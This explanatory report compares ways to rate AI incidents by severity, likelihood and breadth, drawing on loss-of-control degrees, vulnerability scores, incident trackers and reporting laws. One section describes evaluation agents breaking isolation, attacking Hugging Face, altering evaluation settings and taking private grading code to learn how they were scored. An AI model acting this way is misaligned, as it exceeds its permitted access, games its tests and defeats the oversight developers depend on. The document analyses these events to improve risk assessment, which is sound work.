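Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" and proposed three degrees of it. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

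They searched 130 works for passages explaining in detail how AI could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and 12 were specific enough to estimate the cost. They then applied their formula to those estimates to produce the scores in the table.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
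| An AI hacks banks and steals billions | The amount stolen | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Treatment if 1% more US adults have an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems running power grids cause blackouts | 5% to 15% of US and EU demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI systems escalate a US–China conflict | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
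| A security AI locks Americans out of vital systems | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Automated production becomes hard to stop | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI releases a lethal virus | Death of 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
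| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | The world's wealth, averaged with a value for all human lives | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues turn each cost into a score with a logarithm:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. A 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

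The graph has one axis for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. But Stix and colleagues use the same cost for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal line. They explain that the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate a separate cost for persistence. The graph therefore can't distinguish a sudden disaster from a slow one. The email assistant does mild harm to each person but goes unnoticed for years, so it should score low on severity and high on persistence, but it scores 66 on both.

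Using money to represent deaths causes a bigger problem. For the lethal virus, Stix and colleagues value a life at $50,000. At that price, an AI failure that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1 billion and count as a Deviation. US regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million, which would put the threshold at fewer than 140 deaths. The extinction estimate is also inconsistent with the virus estimate. Half of it comes from an older figure of $600 trillion, which at $50,000 a life implies 12 billion people, while the virus estimate assumes 8 billion.

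Stix and colleagues present the boundaries as rough guides and invite others to find better measures. The three degrees are useful even without the dollar figures, since a government can plan differently for events it can contain and events it can't. But Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviations are not loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios cost less than $1.4 billion. People who write about catastrophe naturally choose expensive examples, so this is weak evidence for where to set the lower limit of "loss of control".

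### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

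These facts include no deaths or injuries and no estimate of the cost, and the scales place the break-in very differently:

| Scale | Where the break-in belongs |
|---|---|
| INES, by analogy | Probably Level 1, 2 or 3, because safeguards failed |
| Torino | Nowhere, because the scale rates possible future impacts |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds | No rating for the event, but evidence about what the agents can do |
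| OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers | Some signs of Tier 2, because the agents got around their isolation |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Deviation, unless the losses reached $1.4 billion |

The break-in counts as loss of control under OpenAI's definition, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. It probably doesn't meet Stix and colleagues' definition, because the damage was too small. A law that required companies to report "loss of control" without defining it might or might not cover the break-in.

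The break-in also shows a limit of capability thresholds. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved, and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, not Critical, in cybersecurity. If the agents ran on one of those models, a system below the top threshold still broke into a real company. A threshold describes what one model can do in tests, but hundreds of agents working together may be able to do more.

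The events of 19 July may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is based partly on the danger that a system inside an AI company could manipulate the evidence used to assess its safety. Agents that can change evaluation settings have some of the access they would need to do this. OpenAI discovered the changes, so this was not the irreversible sabotage that the threshold describes. But a developer can't rely on test results to rule out a dangerous ability if the model can alter the test.

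### Near misses

A critic could object that a scale built for extinction is useless almost every time people need it. Stix and colleagues' scale puts the break-in in the same category, Deviation, as their example of an AI agent that bought something without asking its user. Neither event did enough damage to count as loss of control, but in the break-in hundreds of agents got out of their test environment and attacked another company. Stix and colleagues recognise the problem when they call some Deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine", but their scale gives no way to tell which ones.

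One reason to set a high bar for loss of control is that if officials apply the term to every disobedient chatbot, people may stop listening before a real emergency. In the Torino scale's early years, repeated warnings about harmless asteroids damaged NASA's credibility. However, astronomers responded by rewording the scale's low levels, and they kept rating unlikely impacts.

INES offers a better model for AI near misses because it rates failed safeguards as well as harm. Nuclear engineers can count the safeguards that remained after an event because they designed the plant with separate layers. An investigator of an AI incident would have to find out what limited the damage. A firewall may have blocked the agents, a person may have noticed and stopped them, or they may have stopped because they had reached their goal.

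METR's finding about motive therefore matters for the rating. If the agents did little damage only because they wanted information about scoring, then no safeguard protected Hugging Face. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm. By the logic of INES, such a near miss should be rated higher than one in which the last safeguard held, even if both cost the same to clean up.

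## Whether likelihood belongs in the score

INES and the CVSS base score leave likelihood out, while NIST's tables, the Torino scale and the FDA's recall classes include it. People who want to leave it out argue that nobody can estimate it well and that it differs from user to user. The maker of an office assistant can work out what an attacker could steal through a flaw, but not which customers attackers will choose. An estimate can also become outdated quickly if someone publishes a working attack. CVSS therefore keeps threat information in a separate metric, and the US military rates software by its autonomy instead of its probability of failure.

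The opposing argument is that severity scores without likelihood lead teams to fix the wrong problems first. Few organisations can fix everything. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open software flaws in a month. A team that fixes flaws in order of severity score in effect assumes that attackers are equally likely to use each one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that AI developers could repeat this mistake with jailbreaks.

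### Does patching by CVSS score beat chance?

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) compared the CVSS scores of 49,599 software flaws with records of real attacks from the security company Symantec. The percentages below come from their counts.

| CVSS score | Flaws | Flaws used in attacks | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
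| 6 to 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| All | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

A team that fixed everything scoring 9 or more would have spent over 90% of its effort on flaws absent from Symantec's records and missed more than half of the flaws in them. About one in five of the flaws used in attacks scored below 6.

In the raw counts, patching by CVSS score alone does better than picking flaws at random. The top-scoring group is 14% of the flaws but includes 48% of those used in attacks, while a random 14% would include about 14% of them. The counts don't support a common summary of this line of research, repeated by Resilient Cyber, that the two methods are equivalent.

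The stronger claim depends on a second analysis, which uses a method from early research on smoking and lung cancer. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) describes the method as comparing cases with randomly chosen controls that have similar characteristics. In the 2013 version, patching by CVSS score alone reduced risk by 3%. Information about whether a demonstration exists, or whether criminals are selling an attack, could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. But Allodi and Massacci used components of the CVSS score to choose similar flaws, which probably removed some of the differences the full score would have detected.

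Symantec's records also miss attacks by individual hackers on particular companies. Even so, the study is good evidence that CVSS is a weak guide to which flaws attackers will use. CVSS may still measure severity well, because a flaw can be very damaging and attract no attackers. The problem was that US government guidance told organisations to use the base score when deciding what to fix first.

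### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

Besides CVSS, FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, a machine-learning model that uses 1,477 facts about each flaw. These include the flaw's age, the product's maker, its CVSS metrics, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. The model learned from six and a half years of records from network sensors, which detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 flaws, or 6.4%.

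EPSS's developers measured the model's accuracy with precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to use, and recall, the share of used flaws that the model had flagged. A score combining the two across all possible cut-offs, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.429 in the previous version to 0.779. They estimate that a team using EPSS could deal with critical flaws with one-eighth of the effort of a comparable strategy based on CVSS.

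That is strong evidence that likelihood can be forecast for ordinary software. But most of the sensors detect known patterns of attack, so they can miss new ones, and they record attempts whether or not the attacker succeeds. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) adds that EPSS doesn't estimate the damage or account for a customer's own defences, and that FIRST doesn't publish the model or its underlying data. A team still needs a severity rating to distinguish likely events that would do little harm from those that would be disastrous.

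EPSS can score only flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. EchoLeak is listed, but a wrong dose or a privately reported jailbreak normally is not.

### A deadline in place of a number

Carnegie Mellon University and CISA created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. An analyst answers a few questions about a vulnerability and follows a decision tree to an action. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own tree. Its questions cover whether attackers are using the vulnerability, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how much essential work depends on the product, and how an attack would affect public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from "Track" (no immediate action) to "Act" (fix the vulnerability as soon as possible).

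CISA's *Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04* (2026), a repair order issued in June 2026, uses a simpler tree with four questions. CISA's announcement of 10 June lists the same questions and mentions neither CVSS nor SSVC, but CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the directive's deadlines as an SSVC tree. Security Boulevard's *CVSS Is Officially Dead* (2026) reports that CISA revoked the older directive that had required civilian agencies to prioritise by CVSS.

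| Reachable by strangers online? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not on CISA's list of exploited flaws | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
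| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The check is there because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

This is a compromise between the two sides. Nobody has to estimate a probability, but three of the four questions concern signs that an attack is likely. If the email flaw had a catalogue entry, it would probably count as reachable and automatable, since anyone can send the same message to thousands of assistants. If the thief gets only some of the system's files, the deadline is 14 days, falling to three once CISA lists the flaw as exploited. The tree also covers a model that obeys hidden text only occasionally, because a small random chance of total control counts as partial control.

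CISA's directive leaves out much of SSVC's detail about severity. Verma and Hindman (2026) point out in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* that the directive drops the questions about essential work and public well-being. A flaw in a hospital's pump controller can therefore have the same deadline as one in its newsletter server. The directive also rates flaws one at a time, although an attacker may use one to get into a network and another to take it over.

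Missing data is another problem. CISA states that it publishes answers to three of the questions for every catalogued flaw, leaving agencies to determine exposure themselves. But Garrity puts the coverage of CISA's SSVC data at 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data to fill the gap. FedRAMP (2026), the government's security programme for cloud services, requires providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. This protects against overlooked dangers but puts more flaws in the urgent group.

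The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. An agency may then get a longer deadline for a flaw it needs to fix quickly.

CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency required action within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common and doubts that agencies can meet them. Agencies must start following the deadlines by 7 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether the directive prevents break-ins.

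### Failure rates from repeated tests

For AI accidents, the most direct source of likelihood is to run the same kind of task many times and count the failures.

The rate in use may differ from the measured rate because users and testers ask different questions. Suppose the dosing chatbot's rate of 1 in 10,000 came from tests on common drugs only, but 5% of real questions concern rare drugs, for which 1 answer in 100 is dangerous. The real rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, nearly six times the measured one. At a million questions a day, the chatbot gives about 595 dangerous answers rather than the 100 expected from the tests. A company could reduce this error by testing a random sample of real questions, with users' permission, and repeating the test when the model or its users change.

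A test of an attack measures how often an attempt succeeds but not how many people will try. If the email assistant obeys hidden text once in 100 tries and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends 300 messages has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Quantitative misuse models include estimates of the number of attempts as well as their success rate. An analyst describes one kind of attack, then estimates how many groups would attempt it, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. The analyst repeats the estimates for attackers who have help from AI.

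SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine such models in December 2025. It divided each attack into steps and asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, how much an AI system with given scores on two hacking tests would help attackers. It then combined the ranges of estimates in a simulation. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and lets attackers reach more targets.

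Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, the loss rises to about $34 million. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would miss most of this increase.

Errors in the estimates multiply too, so if each of those three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The main weakness is the step from test scores to real attacks, which depends on opinion because there are few well-documented AI-enabled attacks to compare with the estimates. These models describe what an AI system adds to a whole class of attacks, so they can help a developer decide how much to spend on safeguards, but they can't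 easily show which of two jailbreaks to fix first.

### The MIT survey

The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. In one scenario, companies and governments continued their existing practices, and in another, they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The published chart shows the average of the experts' answers.

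The levels cover ten types of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The table shows two of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
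| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

Unlike a single score, this format separates severity from likelihood, so an expert can report that a risk will probably do little harm but has a small chance of doing enormous harm.

However, rare outcomes dominate any total of expected deaths. One point on Catastrophic means a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, or over 10,000 expected deaths. Ninety-nine points on Substantial mean a 99% chance of at most 99 deaths, or no more than about 98 expected deaths. A ranking by expected deaths would therefore depend almost entirely on whether experts gave the top level zero, one or two points. Nobody has a track record of estimating such small chances. Averaging also hides disagreement, because an average of 10 points could mean everyone chose 10, or half chose 0 and half chose 20.

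The question is ambiguous because a risk could cause thousands of minor harms and one severe one in the same five years, but the points have to add up to 100, as if only one level could occur. The financial levels also leave out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Because the survey rates broad risks, an engineer can't use it to choose between two faults in the same product.

### Ranking with a hundredfold uncertainty

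All these sources can leave the likelihood of an attack uncertain by a factor of 100. Whether that ruins a ranking depends on how far apart the severities are. Suppose a company has three faulty AI systems:

| Fault | Cost of each event | Events a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support chatbot gives refunds it shouldn't | $100 | 1,000, from records | $100,000 |
| An attacker steals files through the email assistant | $1 million | 0.01 to 1 | $10,000 to $1 million |
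| An attacker makes an agent erase the company's records and back-ups | $500 million | 0.01 to 1 | $5 million to $500 million |

The erased records rank first even on the lowest estimate. The order of the other two faults is uncertain, because the email theft could cost a tenth as much as the refunds or ten times as much. Choosing a middle value doesn't settle the order. The geometric mean is 0.1 thefts a year, which makes the two faults equally costly, while the ordinary average is about 0.5, which makes the theft five times as costly.

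A severity score would rank the theft above the refunds, which is right only if thefts happen more than once in ten years. The company may find it easier to judge whether thefts are that frequent than to estimate their rate.

If two faults' likelihoods are each uncertain by a factor of 100, we can be certain which fault ranks higher only when the middle estimates of their expected costs differ by more than 100 times. This does not apply when both faults depend on the same unknown. For example, if the same attackers would attempt the theft and the erasure equally often, with the same chance of success, the expected cost of the erasure is 500 times that of the theft, however many attackers there are.

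### What would settle the argument

Software researchers could test CVSS because they had a list of flaws, their scores and a separate record of attacks. Testing severity scores for AI would require the same three things. The list would have to include flaws that nobody ever exploited, since researchers can't tell from incidents alone how many equally serious flaws did no harm. Raters would also have to record their severity scores and likelihood estimates separately, before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could then compare rankings based on severity alone, on severity and estimated likelihood together, and on a few observable signs like CISA's, to see which placed the flaws that later did the most damage nearest the top.

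The record would have to be fairly large. Suppose attackers use 10% of the flaws rated High and 3% of those rated Low. With 500 flaws in each group, they would use about 50 High flaws and 15 Low ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With 50 in each group, they would use about five High flaws and one or two Low ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Attacks on AI are also harder to detect than attacks on software. A network sensor can recognise the code of a known software exploit, but a jailbreak is ordinary language that an attacker can reword. Usually only the developer or its customer has a record of the conversation, so they would have to search their logs and share what they found. They would also have to record when they added safeguards. Otherwise, a high rating for a jailbreak that was fixed before anyone could use it would look like a false alarm.

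With such a record, researchers could start with a simple forecast. The first version of EPSS used only 16 facts about each flaw and ran in a spreadsheet, so companies could use it on flaws they hadn't published.

Checking likelihood estimates for accidents takes less preparation. A developer could publish the failure rate it measured before release and the rate it found in a sample of real conversations six months later. If the two rates were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, there would be little reason to leave likelihood out of ratings for cases like the dosing chatbot. If they often differed by a factor of 100, the rate measured before release would be too unreliable to rank most faults.

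## How breadth of harm is counted

Two faults can be equally likely and do the same damage to each victim, yet one may affect a single person and the other a million. Rating methods record this breadth in different units, or not at all. Anthropic's jailbreak scale counts tasks and targets, 0DIN's counts companies and models, and the CVSS base score doesn't count victims.

The choice of unit can change which of two failures counts as broader. Suppose the attacker in the email case robs a law firm whose files hold data on 3,000 clients. The table compares that one theft with a year of the dosing case, again assuming the chatbot harms 365 people a year.

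| What someone might count | A year of the dosing case | One email theft |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 365 | 3,000 |
| People physically hurt | 365 | None |
| People exposed to the fault | Everyone who asks about a dose | Everyone whose data the assistant can reach |
| Organisations that lose money | Perhaps none | One |

### The MIT scale

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. One of its older scales describes breadth only in words. "Severe" harm can mean that "a small number of humans" were gravely injured or killed, or nearly so, and "critical" harm involves many, but the scale doesn't define how many people count as a small number.

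The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses numbers where it can. It covers 1,600 incidents from the database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. In a ten-incident pilot described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), several models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Ten of the harm types come from an earlier scheme by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

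MIT FutureTech used a closely related scale in its survey of experts, although the tracker's own bands may differ in places. Two of the survey's levels show how the units change from one type of harm to the next:

| Type of harm | Substantial | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| Privacy | Leak of data on up to 1 million people | Leak of data on more than 1 million people |
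| Infrastructure | Disruption across a region, or failure of a critical service | Collapse across a region or country |
| Civil rights | Widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or millions |

Below these, Minor covers leaks affecting up to 1,000 people and severe injuries without loss of life.

A dosing error that puts one patient in hospital is therefore Minor. The rating for all 365 injuries together depends on what "casualties" means. If it includes the injured, the rating is Severe, two levels higher. If it means only deaths, as the wording of Minor suggests, the rating is still Minor when all 365 people recover. The theft from the law firm would then rank above a whole year of dosing injuries, because a leak affecting 3,000 people is Substantial.

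Mylius (2025), who built the tracker's classification tool, warns in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* against comparing levels across types of harm, and doesn't claim that a level means the same thing for each type. But experts in the survey had to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, which requires making that comparison.

The bands also depend partly on what feels right to the people using them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the survey, reports that the Catastrophic band for financial harm originally started at $10 billion. Participants in a six-person trial thought this was too low compared with the other levels, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. This left a gap between Severe and Catastrophic losses, which the researchers accepted because a sixth level would be too much work for the experts.

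Some views in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* count people directly. One is a chart of incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were "either harmed or exposed to risk". The dosing chatbot harms fewer than 1,000 people a year but could expose more than a million to risk, so it would rank near the top of a chart that counted people exposed but would not appear on one that counted only people harmed.

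*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were at level 1 (Negligible) and 10 at level 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported loss, so these counts don't show that most losses were small.

Giudici and colleagues also measured how strongly the ratings for each type of harm cluster together, and suggest that the most clustered types may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm ranked first, but its ratings cluster near the bottom of the scale. It ranked last on the study's other measure, which rises as ratings move towards the top. A regulator who followed the clustering ranking would therefore start with the type of harm rated lowest across the tracker's incidents.

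The tracker rates one incident at a time, which is its biggest limitation for the dosing case. The MIT team acknowledges that the scale therefore misses harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs. If anyone reported the harm to the 365 patients, it would appear as a long list of Minor incidents.

### What the law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a failure can be a serious incident even if it harms only one person. The Act's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers a failure that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters in the dosing case because the patient has to act on the answer before it causes harm.

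According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the duty applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The dosing chatbot would have to belong to one of these groups for the duty to apply.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The number of victims needed depends on the cause:

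| What happened | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone gained access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changed them or stole them | One death or injury |
| The developer lost control of the model | One death or injury |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to make it do so | None, if the deception clearly raised the risk of catastrophe |
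| A catastrophic risk came about | Harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |

Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, used to have its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

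The dosing case fits none of the four rows. The first serious injury could trigger a report in the EU, but even the 365th would not trigger one in California or New York.

"Severe harm" has no agreed size. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument found no definition of the term and had to write their own. They looked at New York's threshold of more than 50 people and at a British security agency's band for severe harm, which includes 101 to 1,000 deaths. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in economic damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An AI failure that killed 80 people at once would pass New York's threshold but not the reviewers' or OpenAI's threshold for deaths.

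The OECD's definitions are meant to help countries compare incidents, though they are not law. Perset and Aranda propose three tiers for actual harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two for potential harm (AI hazard and serious AI hazard). The basic definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so a rater could treat a year of dosing injuries as one incident. California's reference to a single incident makes that much harder.

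### Counting organisations: the Jaguar Land Rover attack

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body, rates major cyber events on a five-point scale that combines financial loss with the number of organisations affected. In late August 2025, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover led to a shutdown of its computer systems. Production at its main UK plants stopped for about five weeks.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) put the event in Category 3. That category covers events that cost organisations' UK operations £1 billion to £5 billion and have a material financial impact on more than 2,700 UK organisations. The centre estimated a loss of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 affected organisations. Its full range for the loss, £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, falls within Category 3, so the centre could choose a category before anyone knew the final loss.

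The attack was concentrated on one company, Jaguar Land Rover, so a count of hacked companies would have put its breadth at one. But it also affected other organisations, including suppliers whose orders were cancelled and dealers whose systems were intermittently unavailable. The centre contrasts the attack with the WannaCry malware, which spread between organisations, and with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted thousands of firms at once.

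This way of counting would suit some AI failures. If an AI agent handled all of a manufacturer's orders and stopped working, most of the victims might be suppliers who had never used the agent. A score for the agent alone would not include the harm to them.

But the dosing case would get no rating on the scale, however many patients the chatbot injured, unless organisations also lost a lot of money. Losses to households don't count towards either condition. The centre describes suppliers cutting pay and laying off staff after the attack, but the criteria for Category 3 include only money and organisations.

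### Separating reports, use and harm

Incident databases can make AI look more dangerous when people are only using it more or reporting it more. Mengesha and colleagues separate these effects with a method borrowed from epidemiology. The idea can be written as a product:

Recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

Suppose use of the dosing chatbot triples, harm per question halves, and the share of injuries that reach a database rises from 1% to 4%. The number of recorded incidents rises sixfold (3 × 0.5 × 4), even though each question is half as dangerous.

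The method begins with a precise question in four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the dosing chatbot, the analyst might ask how many of the patients who ask it about a dose are injured each year by following its answer. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has changed.

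If exposure and harm per use are both rising, the trend is "escalating", and if both are falling, it is "receding". If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, the trend is "mitigating". If exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, it is "concentrating". Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer when experts' plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100.

The worked example concerns people in the United States who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The last two rows of the table show the matching entries in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports.

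| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, far less than the six- to tenfold increase the databases alone would suggest. The chance that any one conversation was harmful fell by almost half. (The paper swaps the numerator and denominator in this last division but gives roughly the right answer.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%. They give a 9.8% probability that it is escalating, and the remaining 31.6% is unclassifiable.

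The evidence for the fall in harm per conversation is thin, because it comes from OpenAI's own tests. In those tests, undesired responses dropped from about 60% to 20% and then 8% as new models replaced old ones in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every other company's chatbots improved by the same amount at the same time. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations for the tests, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. An error that is the same in both years doesn't affect the comparison between them, but the comparison would be wrong if other companies' chatbots improved more or less than OpenAI's.

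Mengesha and colleagues point out that total harm can be large and growing even when the trend is "mitigating", meaning that the rate of harm is falling.

SORT works less well for attacks because attackers don't announce how many times they have tried, and failed attempts rarely appear in records. In the other worked cases, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. In the email case, a company might know how many messages its assistant read, but most of those messages aren't attacks.

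### One incident or a thousand

Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six concern individuals, three describe safety tests and three describe wider patterns, such as OpenAI's figures on users with signs of suicidal thinking. The number of entries is therefore not the number of people affected. Using software, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

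Sidhu and colleagues list the underlying question as an open problem: when one model harms many people, or the same failure keeps recurring, is it one incident or many? The answer can change which failure comes first. Suppose a billing chatbot overcharges 1,000 customers by $5,000 each, and a purchasing agent at another company pays a false invoice for $900,000. On the MIT survey's bands, where Minor losses start at $10,000 and Substantial ones at $1 million, they rate as follows:

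| | Billing chatbot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $5 million | $900,000 |
| Rating if each loss is an incident | 1,000 Negligible incidents | 1 Minor incident |
| Rating if losses with the same cause are one incident | 1 Substantial incident | 1 Minor incident |

If each loss counts as a separate incident, the chatbot ranks second by severity but has by far the most incidents. If losses with the same cause count as one incident, it ranks first by severity and ties on number of incidents.

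The main reason to count these harms as one is that they have one cause, and a single repair might stop them all. Counting them together also shows the total harm. A reviewer who handles a thousand small refunds one by one may never look at the chatbot.

One reason to count the harms from one failure separately is that each victim needs their own refund or treatment. Victims' circumstances may also differ in ways that matter. One patient may have had no pharmacist to check the dose, and another may have had a kidney disease that made an ordinary dose dangerous. If the failure is recorded as a single entry, a count of incidents also doesn't show whether it harmed ten people or ten thousand.

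Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, recurring incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses DORA as a precedent for the pattern criterion in its escalation test, which would also apply within a set period. The criterion covers three kinds of shared cause: technical, such as the same model or dataset; similar behaviour in different models, such as making things up; and a shared context, such as the same attacker or the same way of using AI.

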